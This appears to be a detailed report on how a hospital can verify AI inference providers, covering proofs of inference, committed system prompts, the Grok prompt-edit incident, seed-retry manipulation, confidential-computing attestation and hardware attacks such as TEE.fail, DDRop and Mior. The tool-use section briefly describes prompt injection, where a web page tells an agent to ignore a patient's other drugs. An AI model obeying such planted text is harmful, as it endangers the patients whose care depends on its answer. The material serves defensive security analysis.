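A check that usually misses cheating can still make it unprofitable. Running the model on the earlier test request cost 0.13 cents. If cheating saves half of that, the hospital audits 1% of answers, and each audit has Lim and Yong's 3/161 chance of finding the false chunk, a fine of about $3.50 for each falsified answer it catches cancels the expected gain. The contract has to treat a missing proof as a failed one, because a provider would otherwise decline to answer when the audit picks chunks that would expose it.

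Outside comparisons and fingerprints are poor grounds for an automatic fine, since an old prompt format can look like cheating, but they are good reasons to ask questions or change provider. A referee who recomputes the disputed step can identify exactly which number is false, which is much better evidence for a penalty.

These methods offer little protection against a single dangerous answer. If the provider deletes "not" from "is not safe with this patient's kidneys", that is about one wrong choice in 96 tokens. FlashProve-Next's 105 checks on word choice would miss it a third of the time, so a provider that could retry would need about three attempts to get the edit through. Song explicitly excludes such small edits from the guarantee. An outside comparison cannot detect them, and a fingerprint of the edited text would still be valid.

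Before a doctor acts on an answer like this, the hospital needs a check that covers every token. With a closed model, that means a full proof, if the provider offers one. With an open model, the hospital can recompute the answer from the same seed on a machine it trusts, or send the request to two independent providers and compare the answers. Either takes seconds and costs a fraction of a cent, so a proof is worth using mainly when the weights are secret or the hospital would trust nobody else with the notes.

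## Can a provider prove which system prompt and settings it used?

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, the xAI chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), it did so in reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. Two days later, xAI said that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

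xAI then published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the edit had got around xAI's review process, and that xAI promised stricter checks and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. In February, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change after Grok briefly censored some sources.

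Publishing a prompt doesn't prove that the provider uses it. The file on GitHub and the text on the server are separate copies, so someone who can edit the server's copy without review can leave the public one unchanged. People noticed the Grok edit because it was crude. If it had only made Grok slightly more favourable to one company's drugs, the public file would have looked the same and few users would have suspected anything.

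It is also hard to tell afterwards which prompt was used for an answer. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the edited prompt was the cause. A proof attached to that answer could at least have shown whether the model had been given the edited prompt.

### Showing the prompt or committing to it

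A proof of inference covers the exact sequence of tokens the model read. The sequence usually starts with the system prompt, followed by the user's text, with special marker tokens between them. If the provider adds a single word, the proof covers a different input.

Sable requires the user to see the whole sequence. Suppose the hospital wrote its own system prompt and the reseller quietly added "reply in at most two sentences". The provider can prove its answer only for the longer sequence, so the hospital's software rejects the proof because it doesn't match the sequence the software built. For open models, fingerprints can detect such changes with less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) reports no missed changes and no false alarms in its tests.

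Text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, so the hospital and the provider have to agree on how to do it. If a model's vocabulary contains "un", "safe" and "unsafe", the word "unsafe" can be one token or two. The model treats these as different inputs and may answer them differently. This is another reason for the hospital to convert the text itself, using the model's published rules.

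Many providers keep their system prompts secret, so their users can't build the model's full token sequence. In FlashProve-Next, Song's design, the provider commits to the prompt, its templates and its sampling settings by hashing them together with a random value. The provider then combines this hash with the commitment to the weights and publishes the result as a single identifier. Each proof takes the prompt as a private input and shows that it matches the identifier. The proof also shows that the model's token sequence consists of this prompt, the user's text and the template's markers in the right order. The provider pads the prompt to a fixed length so that the proof doesn't reveal its original length.

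Song also has to prevent the secret prompt and the user's text from affecting each other's tokens. The system converts each part to tokens separately, so no token spans a boundary. Marker tokens can come only from the template. Otherwise, someone could put text that imitates a marker in a patient's file, and the model might read what follows as instructions from the provider.

In Song's demonstration, the user could see only 25 of the 152 tokens. Of the rest, 11 belonged to a hidden system prompt and 116 to hidden reasoning. The verifier rejected 13 kinds of tampering, including an altered hidden prompt.

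FlashProve-Next always checks that the system prompt is in the sequence, but it checks the computation only at random. A 200-token prompt is less than 1% of a 27,000-token request, so the random checks would often miss false computation on it. The model might therefore not follow the prompt even when the prompt is in the sequence.

### What a committed prompt reveals

If the hospital sees the same identifier in June as in March, the provider has committed to the same weights, prompt and settings. If everyone else finds that identifier in a transparency log, the hospital also knows it isn't getting a special prompt.

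With such a system, editing the server's copy of Grok's prompt would have made every later proof fail. To get valid proofs again, the editor would have had to publish a new identifier with a new setup proof, which took about an hour of GPU time for Song's model with 0.6 billion weights. Anyone watching the log would have seen that something had changed, but not whether it was one word of the prompt or all of the weights. If a provider improved its prompt every week, it would publish a new identifier every week, and the hospital would have to decide each time whether to repeat its March trial.

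A commitment can't show whether a secret prompt is fair, because even a prompt that is the same for everyone can lead the model to treat users differently. For example, a provider could include the instruction "If the user works at a hospital, recommend our partner's drugs" in every request, though it would apply only to hospital workers.

The provider could prove simple properties of the prompt, since the prompt is already a private input to the proof. For example, it could prove that the prompt includes the hospital's required safety paragraph word for word, or that it names no drug company. But the prompt could still cancel the safety paragraph in the next sentence, or describe a company without naming it. The provider could also commit to a second model as a judge and prove that the judge found no commercial instructions in the prompt. The hospital would then depend on the judge's accuracy,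 and the provider could reword the prompt until the judge approved it.

An independent auditor could read the prompt and confirm that it matches the commitment. In Song's design, one hash covers both the prompt and the secret key that drives random word choice, so opening it would also give the auditor the key. The provider could avoid this by committing to the prompt separately. The hospital would then have to trust the auditor's judgement, but not the provider's claim about which prompt it uses.

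Many providers also run a guardrail, a separate program that screens requests for misuse. Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt to Claude Fable 5, and the service refused flagged prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of the model, reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. A proof of inference would have shown which model answered, because the two models would have different commitments, but it would not have shown that the classifiers ran.

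A classifier is usually a model too, so Song suggests committing to it separately. The provider could then prove that the agreed classifier ran on the doctor's request and allowed it. Some guardrails are ordinary code, such as a check against a list of banned words, and attestation can cover these along with the rest of the serving code.

### Retrying until the answer is convenient

Suppose the doctor asks which of two blood thinners suits a patient, and the answer begins with the drug's name. The model's score for drug A is 2.2 higher than its score for drug B. Sable gives A a weight of 4,096 and B a weight of 4,096 × e^-2.2, which rounds to 454. The total is 4,550, so B has a 10% chance. Sable uses the seed to derive a number from 0 to 4,549, then picks A if the number is below 4,096 and B otherwise.

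Sable divides the gap between the scores by the temperature setting, so a lower temperature makes the choice less random. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap becomes 4.4, B's weight falls to 50, and its chance falls to 1.2%. At 0, the model always picks A.

Now suppose that the maker of drug B pays the provider, and the provider can choose the seed. The provider runs the model on the prompt once to get the scores, then tries seeds until one gives B. This takes ten tries on average, and each needs only a little hashing. The provider can then give a valid proof that the committed model, with this seed, recommended drug B. It could do this for every patient with a similar question.

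Sable prevents this by having the hospital send a nonce with each request. The seed is a hash of the nonce, the commitment to the weights, the prompt and the settings, so the provider gets only one seed per request and B keeps its 10% chance. The proof also covers the temperature, so the provider can't raise it to give B better odds.

The provider can still refuse to answer when the seed gives A, by reporting that the server is busy. The hospital's software then tries again with a new nonce and therefore a new seed. If the software retries up to five times, the chance of getting B rises from 10% to 47%. If it retries until it gets an answer, the answer is always B, after nine refusals on average.

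Solberg suggests that users count refusals for each prompt, or send the nonce only after the provider has committed to answering. If one request in a hundred normally fails, nine failures in a row on one question are very suspicious. An outage could also cause them, so the hospital should check whether its other requests failed at the same time. The simplest defence in Sable is to resend the same nonce with the same prompt. The seed stays the same, so the provider gains nothing by refusing. At a temperature of 0, refusals don't matter because the seed doesn't affect the output.

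FlashProve-Next does not prevent the provider from retrying. Its random choices depend on the user's nonce and a second nonce that the provider picks. The second nonce protects the weights, because a user who could repeat the random choices with slightly different prompts would learn about the model's hidden scores. But the provider can try many values of its own nonce and keep the one that gives B. Song explicitly excludes this from the guarantee. As a standard remedy, the provider could commit to its nonce before seeing the user's. Neither side could then steer the result, though the provider could still refuse to continue.

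### Short answers, hidden reasoning and replays

Sable's rule about where an answer may end depends on the agreed maximum length. If the provider sets the maximum at 40 tokens, an answer that stops there is valid even if the warning about the patient's kidneys would have come next. The hospital therefore has to set the limit itself and check that the proof uses it. Song allows an empty answer only if the length limit leaves no room for a token, the user cancels before the first one, or a public code indicates that a classifier blocked the request. Without a proof for the classifier, the hospital has to trust the provider's claim that the classifier blocked the request.

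Many models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and the user chooses how much with an effort setting. The user often pays for these hidden tokens, so a provider could charge for high effort and run the model at low effort. Song puts the instructions for each effort level in the committed templates, and the proof shows that the provider inserted the right ones. The proof also covers the token counts returned with the answer, which makes it harder to bill for reasoning that never happened. But the default thresholds that let a provider skip nearly half of the computation also let it replace nearly half of the generated tokens. The proof also still passes if the model cuts its reasoning short despite a high-effort instruction.

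Sable can't keep reasoning hidden at all, because the user needs every token the model wrote in order to check the proof.

A provider can also save money by returning an old answer. Solberg notes that this is harmless for a repeated prompt at a temperature of 0, since the model would give the same answer again. At higher temperatures it can mislead. A doctor might ask the same question five times to see how often the answer changes, and five copies of one stored answer would look like firm agreement. If each request includes a fresh nonce, the proof for an old answer won't match the new request.

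In a long conversation, the provider could drop or replace earlier messages. To prevent this, FlashProve-Next returns a hash, called an anchor, with each answer. The anchor covers the previous anchor, the latest message and answer, and any hidden reasoning that the model will need later. The next proof must show that the model read exactly the history that the last anchor covers. If the doctor mentioned an allergy in the first message, the provider can't leave that message out of the history when the model answers the ninth. The hospital has to keep the latest anchor, or the provider could return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue from there.

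### When the model uses tools

An agent is a model that works in steps and can call tools, such as a calculator or a web search. The tool's output becomes part of the text the model reads next. If the provider runs the tool, it can invent the output and then give a valid proof of what the model did with it. Song's proofs show which tool outputs the model read, but not whether those outputs are true.

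*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) also proves the tool outputs. One of its methods is a zkVM, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. Suppose the agent estimates a male patient's kidney function with a common formula: 140 minus his age, times his weight in kilograms, divided by 72 times the creatinine level in his blood. For an 80-year-old man who weighs 60 kilograms and has a level of 1.5, the result is 33. A zkVM proof shows that the program gave 33 for these inputs, so the provider can't change the result to 63 and make a full dose look safe. The proof can't show that the laboratory measured the creatinine correctly.

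For websites, Wang and colleagues use zkTLS, which proves that a page came from a particular site over an encrypted connection. Ordinary web encryption can't prove this, because both ends of the connection hold the same keys, so the provider could write a fake page and encrypt it as the site would have. In most zkTLS designs, a third party holds part of the key or relays the traffic, so the provider can't forge a page alone. The user must then trust the third party not to collude with the provider.

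Even an honestly produced zkTLS proof shows only what the site sent. The drug's page may be out of date, or the site may show AI agents a different page from the one people see. The page may also contain text written to manipulate the model, such as an instruction to ignore the patient's other drugs. The proof of the whole run is still valid if the model follows such an instruction.

*zkAgent* proves all the steps of a run in a single pass through the model. For GPT-2 and a 512-token record, proving takes 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes. Checking the proof takes 0.42 seconds, compared with more than an hour for zkGPT. In a test on a real coding assistant's run, proving took 100 seconds. Proving would take far longer for a model large enough to be a useful agent.

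A proof of the record also doesn't show what the provider did outside it. The record may show that the model asked to order one box of tablets, even though the provider's software ordered ten. Tools give the provider new ways to retry, too. Even if the hospital's nonce fixes the seed, a web search can return different results a minute later, which may change the model's conclusion. A provider that wants the model to recommend drug B could repeat the search until it does, then prove only that run.

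## How can a user check the serving code?

A proof of inference covers the model's arithmetic, but the serving code also decrypts the doctor's request, decides how much of the patient's file reaches the model, and writes logs. The proof can't show that the machine didn't keep a copy of the request. Attestation can help because it identifies the whole program before the hospital sends the notes.

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes each step for a system that summarises people's WhatsApp messages.

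### From power-on to answer

The chain starts with a secret number burned into each of the server's AMD CPUs. A small security processor inside the CPU derives a signing key from this secret and the version numbers of the chip's firmware (its built-in software). AMD issues a certificate for that key.

The serving code runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the chip encrypts. The host, the ordinary software that manages the physical machine, can start and stop the virtual machine but can't read its memory. At launch, the security processor hashes the first software the virtual machine will run, including the core of the operating system and a small start-up disk. The start-up disk contains the hash of the main disk and checks the main disk against it before continuing. A program on the main disk then checks the serving code, the weights and the system prompts,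 which arrive separately.

Suppose a Meta employee adds code to the main disk that copies every message to a file. The disk no longer matches the hash in the start-up disk, so the check fails. If the employee also updates that hash, the start-up disk changes, and so does the launch measurement.

The GPU has its own key and makes its own report. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU signs a reply containing the nonce and measurements of its state. The virtual machine compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. In Meta's system, the virtual machine shuts down if they don't match, and otherwise exchanges only encrypted data with the GPU. The phone relies on the measured software to have made this check and doesn't repeat it.

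When a user asks for a summary, the app sends a nonce. The virtual machine creates a new key pair, and the security processor signs a report that ties the launch measurement to the nonce and the new public key. The app then makes these comparisons:

| What the app receives | What it compares this with |
|---|---|
| The nonce | The nonce it has just sent |
| The hash of a public key, inside the signed report | The public key the server is using for this connection |
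| The signature on the report | AMD's certificates, ending in a root key built into the app |
| The chip's firmware versions | Minimum versions built into the app |
| Measurements of the virtual machine, serving code, weights and prompts | Log entries signed by the internet company Cloudflare |
| The list of withdrawn releases | The releases the server is running |

If everything matches, the app sends the encrypted messages. Meta publishes the list of withdrawn releases every three hours, and each signature on it is valid for 24 hours. A dishonest server could therefore hide the withdrawal of a faulty release for about a day.

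A provider can similarly protect its weights by storing them encrypted and releasing the key only to approved software. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, common software for running programs in the cloud, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data without invalidating the machine's attestation. Their system therefore measures the AI program separately and releases keys only to that program.

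### What auditors found in Meta's chain

Before launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine its system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe. Two of the severe issues involved data that the measurement left out. The virtual machine read a settings file after the chip had taken its measurement, and one setting tells Linux to load extra code into every program. A Meta insider could have used this setting to copy messages, and every comparison in the app would still have succeeded. The host also gave the virtual machine an unmeasured description of the hardware. A malicious host could have added a fake device to this description to gain access to the protected memory.

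In two other cases, the app made the wrong comparison or none at all. It read the firmware version from the report instead of from AMD's certificate, but compromised old firmware could write any version number in the report. The report also contained no nonce from the app, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have saved its report and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely.

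Meta fixed all four of these. Of the 28 issues, it resolved 16 fully and four partly, and chose to leave eight minor ones unfixed. A second company, NCC Group, listed 21 findings of its own, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to Meta's implementation rather than to the idea of a TEE, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

### From a hash to readable code

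A matching measurement shows that the server runs a particular program, but not whether that program copies the notes. Someone has to read the code and confirm that the measured program was built from it.

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the machine code that the chip measures. Compiling the same source twice can give different files, and therefore different hashes, because the compiler may record the time or folder names in the file. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same file and can compare its hash with the one in the attestation. Without a reproducible build, a researcher has to work from the machine code, which is much slower to read, or trust the provider that the published source matches it. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress but still finds full reproducibility hard.

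The provider also has to put every release in a transparency log, and the user's device has to reject any program that isn't in the log. Otherwise, the provider could publish clean source code but run a different program for one hospital, and that program would still have a valid attestation.

Few users will read the code, so most depend on researchers who do. One researcher's discovery protects everyone whose device accepts the same releases. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws in its system.

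If only auditors may read the code, the hospital has to trust that they are competent and independent, though the provider usually chooses and pays them. Their findings also go out of date. Meta replaces the base image of its virtual machine about once a week, which would mean about sixty new versions between the August 2025 audits and October 2026.

### Four designs compared

In Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for phone users, Google checks the measurement. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, an audit for NCC Group by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), describes the process. The phone has one of Google's public keys built in. Google's key store uses the matching private key only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages programs across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore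 has to trust that Google checked the measurement.

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the audit and reported 11 findings, three of medium risk and none higher. They concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against Google "as a whole organization". Google could, for example, make Borg Prime approve a modified server that copies users' data. Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable, because Google also designs the AI chips. That is a good argument about secret changes to the chips, but Google would find it much harder to hide a change to the software if people outside the company could check the attestation.

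At the time of the audit, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could check the serving code. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a public list of the programs' hashes, which can reveal that a program has changed but not what it does. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promised to publish the software images of every production build, and to have devices send data only to servers that attest to running one of them (quoted in Willison 2024). Apple has also released part of the source code, according to 9to5Mac. But Apple also designed the original servers' chips, and Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation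 keys.

Apple's newer servers partly address this objection. In June 2026, Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors wherever a compromised component could leak user data. One company's keys would then not be enough to forge the attestation. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every machine in the Google fleet. It introduced these protections gradually during a summer preview and promised to publish all the compiled binaries. According to InfoQ (2026), Apple keeps its own servers running in parallel and planned an updated security guide for later in 2026.

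Meta gives its binaries to "eligible researchers" instead of the public. Researchers may wait 90 days for a release that contains a security fix another company wants to keep secret for now, even though the server already runs that release. The weights and system prompts stay private, so their hashes show when they change but not what they contain. Cloudflare's log is a simple list without a Merkle tree, so users can't ask for the consistency proofs described earlier and have to trust Cloudflare not to keep two versions of the list.

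The fourth design, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out principles and risks for a system that would protect both the users' text and the developer's weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* draws on it to argue that attestation has to be mutual when the model is secret. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for private AI on standard server hardware, calls it a "high-level design", which gives the hospital no server to check.

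| Design | Who compares the measurement | What outsiders can examine | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Images of every production build, and part of the source code | In use on Apple chips, with an extension to Google's data centres since summer 2026 |
| Meta Private Processing | The user's device | Binaries, for eligible researchers | In use, with an updated white paper in October 2026 |
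| Google Private AI Compute | Google's own servers | Hashes of the programs, with code open only to auditors | In use, with outside inspection planned in November 2025 |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Depends on who builds it | The design paper | Published as a design in June 2025 |

Google and Meta also route requests through other companies' relays, which hide the user's network address. An attacker who has broken into one server then can't easily direct a chosen person's requests to it.

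These systems were built for phone users. A hospital could instead buy a business service such as Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that Intel runs the service that checks the attestation. If the server uses an Intel processor, the hospital relies on Intel both to make the processor and to check its attestation.

### The cost of confidential GPUs

Schambach and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, an NVIDIA Hopper GPU, with and without protection. The protected system took 74% longer between tokens with one request at a time and 35% longer with 64 requests at once.

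Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can lose much less throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1 to 3% on B200 GPUs with well-configured software. With standard settings, the loss was 30 to 40%, close to the Hopper results, so software may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they compared each protected run with an unprotected one on the same machine. They did not test whether the protection works.

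The extra time comes from communication, since the GPU computes as fast as before. The main processor sends the GPU many small instructions, and each takes about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. In a test with about 181 instructions per step, protection raised each step's time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software recorded the instructions in advance and sent them together, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. When a model is spread over several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them also adds time, which better software can reduce but not eliminate.

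At 3%, protection would add about 0.004 cents to the cost of the earlier test request, compared with 6.4 cents for a Sable proof.

### The app that makes the comparisons

The program that checks the provider's server usually comes from the provider. Meta writes WhatsApp, which contains the AMD root key, the minimum firmware versions and Cloudflare's public key used in the check. If Meta released a version that skipped the check, the user would see the same screen. A malicious app could also read messages before encrypting them, whatever code the server runs. Anderson and colleagues' audit of Google's system did not cover the phone apps.

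A web page gives even less protection. The browser normally downloads the page's code again on each visit, so the provider could send one hospital a version without the checks, and nobody else would see it. An app from a public store is harder to tailor to one user, and researchers can keep a copy to examine.

WhatsApp users can export a record of their requests, including the attestation report, AMD's certificates and Cloudflare's signature. An expert can check these with separate software to find out whether the app accepted a server it should have rejected. But the app itself writes the record, so a malicious version could send a second copy of the messages elsewhere and leave that copy out of the record.

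It is safer to get the checking program from someone other than the provider. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype from a Stanford group in which a program on the user's laptop agrees on a key with the protected server and checks its attestation. The hospital could have its staff compile such a program from source and review every update. The program would encrypt the notes directly for the attested software, so the reseller couldn't read the text it forwarded. The hospital would then have to trust whoever wrote and reviewed the program, but they need not work for the provider.

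### Approved code can still leak

Some data leaves Meta's protected system by design. When the model needs current information, it writes a search query based on the user's prompt and conversation and sends it in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Each prompt can lead to five queries of up to 100 characters. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, shows the user each query, and lets users turn search off. Still, Meta would learn a good deal about a patient from a query like "blood thinner dose dialysis age 84", and the attestation would remain valid.

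User data can also leak through logs. Meta's virtual machine exports only text log messages that match an approved list, and the list is part of the measured software. Researchers can see the rules, but Meta's engineers decide which messages are harmless. At Google, Anderson and colleagues watched over a shared screen as three programs were deliberately crashed. None of the programs saved its memory, but the crash tool displayed their error messages, which might have contained user data. Google replied that it removes everything except fixed text from such messages, but can't rule out bugs in the removal. The auditors lacked the access to test this.

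Code can also leak prompts without writing anything down. To turn text into tokens, a program repeatedly looks up pairs of letters or word parts in a table. The chip encrypts the table, but a malicious host can see which parts of memory the program reads. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack on Intel's confidential virtual machines that used the pattern of reads to reconstruct prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals. The program was ordinary tokenizer code, and a hospital that checked its measurement would have accepted it.

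The remedy is to read memory in a pattern that doesn't depend on the text. A standard method for doing this makes the tokenizer about 19 times slower. Lee and colleagues keep several shuffled copies of the table and reshuffle the used ones in the background, while the GPU is already processing the first part of the prompt. For prompts of realistic length, the first token of the answer arrives as quickly as it would without the protection. An observer can still see how long the prompt is.

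## How far can the inference hardware be trusted?

Attestation is meant to protect the hospital from the server's operator, but the operator has physical access to the server. The operator's technicians can open the case, swap parts and attach equipment to the circuit board. The chip's signature proves little if they can extract its keys that way or change what it measures.

Chip makers don't promise to stop someone from attaching a device to the memory wires while a server is running. Their processors do encrypt data before sending it to the memory modules, so someone who steals a module gets only scrambled data. Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides on the company's protection for confidential virtual machines, lists "Attacking voltage/data buses while system is running" among the attacks it does not cover. When researchers demonstrated such an attack in October 2025, AMD planned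 no fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP", according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel, which sells a similar protection called TDX, stood by its "previous out of scope statement for these types of physical attacks" in Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

The guarantee therefore covers a dishonest operator who works through software, but not one with a soldering iron.

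### Reading a key from the memory wires

The October 2025 attack, TEE.fail, uses an interposer, a small board that picks up the signals passing between the processor and a memory module. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster* that they built their interposer from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker must also control the server's operating system.

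The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same scrambled text. An eavesdropper can't read a value but can recognise it when it appears again. If a clinic always writes "positive" as one code and "negative" as another, anyone who learns one patient's result can read everyone else's. Signing software fetches values from memory in an order that depends on its secret key, and the researchers used this to recover an attestation key by watching the software produce one signature.

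The researchers took the key from an Intel machine with up-to-date firmware and full trusted status. Intel's chips use this key to certify their other attestation keys, so the researchers could sign any report. They ran an unprotected chat program for a language model, and it also passed NVIDIA's attestation because they presented a reply from a genuine GPU in another computer. In designs like Meta's, the attested virtual machine checks the GPU on the user's behalf, so if the report about the virtual machine is false, the user can't rely on the GPU check either.

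### One leaked key, many machines

The certificates behind an attestation report show that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, but not that the key exists only on that chip. Someone with a copy of the key can sign a report on any computer, using whatever measurement the hospital expects. If they also redirect the hospital's connection, they could use that report to impersonate the provider, even if nobody has tampered with the provider's servers.

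Software that accepts any chip with a valid certificate is only as safe as the worst-guarded chip of that kind in the world. If a million such chips are in use, and each key independently has a one-in-a-million chance of having leaked, the chance that at least one has leaked is about 63%.

A breach does more damage when many machines share the same key. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all hold the same master key inside their protected environments. They broke into one machine's environment and obtained the master key, which gave them access to the whole network's private data. An AI developer takes a similar risk if it releases one decryption key for its weights to every server with a valid report.

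In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's customer forum, Elod points out that someone could extract a key from a processor months or years before it is installed, sell the processor second-hand and use the key later. Locking the server room would not protect the buyer, because the key would have been stolen before the processor arrived.

### Making a write disappear

TEE.fail only reads memory traffic, whereas DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, changes the memory's contents. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, put the cost of the parts at $159. The attacker needs control of the server's software and a few minutes of physical access to insert the board. The rest of the attack runs in software.

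The board can make a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old value stays in place and still decrypts correctly. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, so a reader can't tell when the latest entry is missing.

The researchers used this on Intel's TDX to break the separation between virtual machines. Trusted firmware normally blanks a new table that defines which memory a virtual machine may use. If that write disappears, the table keeps the contents the attacker prepared earlier, and the attacker's virtual machine can reach memory that belongs to others. The researchers put a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form, and then restored the original settings. Each attempt to switch on debug mode had a 50% chance of success.

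They also launched their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. The genuine Intel chip then signed a report containing the false measurement. No key had leaked, so revoking keys would not have helped. TDX has an optional stronger mode that blocks the debug-mode attack, but the forged measurement worked there too. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, while earlier attacks only read data from it.

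The attack also interferes with virtual machines on AMD's processors. AMD had already declined to fix an earlier physical attack by some of the same researchers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes that earlier attack as "outside the scope of the published threat model".

### Breaking the protection without opening the case

No such exclusion covers ETH Zurich's Mior attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker needs control of the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) and the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware), plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card. A cloud operator has all three, and AMD designed SEV-SNP assuming that the operator might misuse them.

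When an AMD server starts, the security processor fills in a table that records who owns each part of memory. Its writes travel over the chip's internal network, which the untrusted BIOS helps configure. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how researchers redirected the security processor's reads and writes from main memory to a device they controlled. The start-up checks passed even though part of the real table was never filled in.

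The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections. In all 1,000 attempts, the team turned on debugging for a virtual machine whose settings forbade it, then read and changed its memory. They also copied a harmless program's measurement into a malicious virtual machine, so AMD's security processor attested that the malicious machine was running the harmless program. They tested one recent processor, the EPYC 9135, and think two older generations may be vulnerable too.

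AMD took responsibility for this flaw. It lists a firmware fix dated August 2026 and planned to give server makers a further update in December. Each server maker then has to pass the update on to its customers, and the provider has to install it.

Mior is one of several related attacks. Fabricked, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, could also forge attestation reports, and AMD had already released firmware against it, Tom's Hardware reported. Mior exploits a separate flaw. On their project site, XCA, the researchers argue that the settings of AMD's internal network form a web that "cannot be exhaustively tested or formally verified at scale". If they are right, more attacks of this kind will probably follow, and patches for earlier attacks won't stop them.

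A hospital also needs to know whether a provider has installed the patches. AMD's chips derive their signing key from a built-in secret and the firmware's version numbers, so a machine with old firmware should not be able to sign as an updated one. But Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract that secret from EPYC Milan server chips, a generation from 2021. Anyone who has the secret can compute the key for any firmware version and claim to be up to date.

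### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A report can be accurate and still mislead the user. Suppose the hospital's software connects to an impostor, which forwards the nonce to a genuine protected machine and returns the real report it receives. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the measurement is correct, so the hospital encrypts the notes for the impostor.

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar describes how a team led from TU Dresden found such relay attacks in several products that use attested TLS, which adds attestation to the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections. One of these products was Meta's system for WhatsApp, even though its app compares the key in the report with the key on the connection. Sardar notes that Trail of Bits had not found the problem in its extensive security review. In July 2026, SC Media reported in *Confidential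 computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* that the team had tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and that none stopped the relay.

The problem is hard to fix because a report sent during the set-up can't cover the keys that will protect the user's data, which don't exist yet. The two sides first agree on temporary keys for the set-up messages, then use the completed set-up to derive the final keys (Sardar, 2026, slides). Sardar proposes sending the report after the set-up and tying it to the final keys. This design was still undergoing formal analysis when Sardar presented it.

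Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, from a company that sells confidential computing, objects to headlines that called the core of the technology broken. It argues that the researchers broke one way of building a connection, not the hardware or attestation itself. This distinction is fair, and it means providers can fix the flaw without buying new chips. But *TLS and TEEs*, from the affected vendor Cocos AI, acknowledges that the researchers found every current product that attests during connection set-up vulnerable, so a hospital could not have avoided the flaw by choosing another of them.

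### Defences and what they leave open

The most direct defence against DDRop is memory freshness, which means the processor checks that each value it reads is the latest one written. It could do this by keeping a version number for every block of memory and protecting those numbers from tampering. If the version number were also an input to the encryption, the same value would have a different ciphertext after each write, which would also stop TEE.fail.

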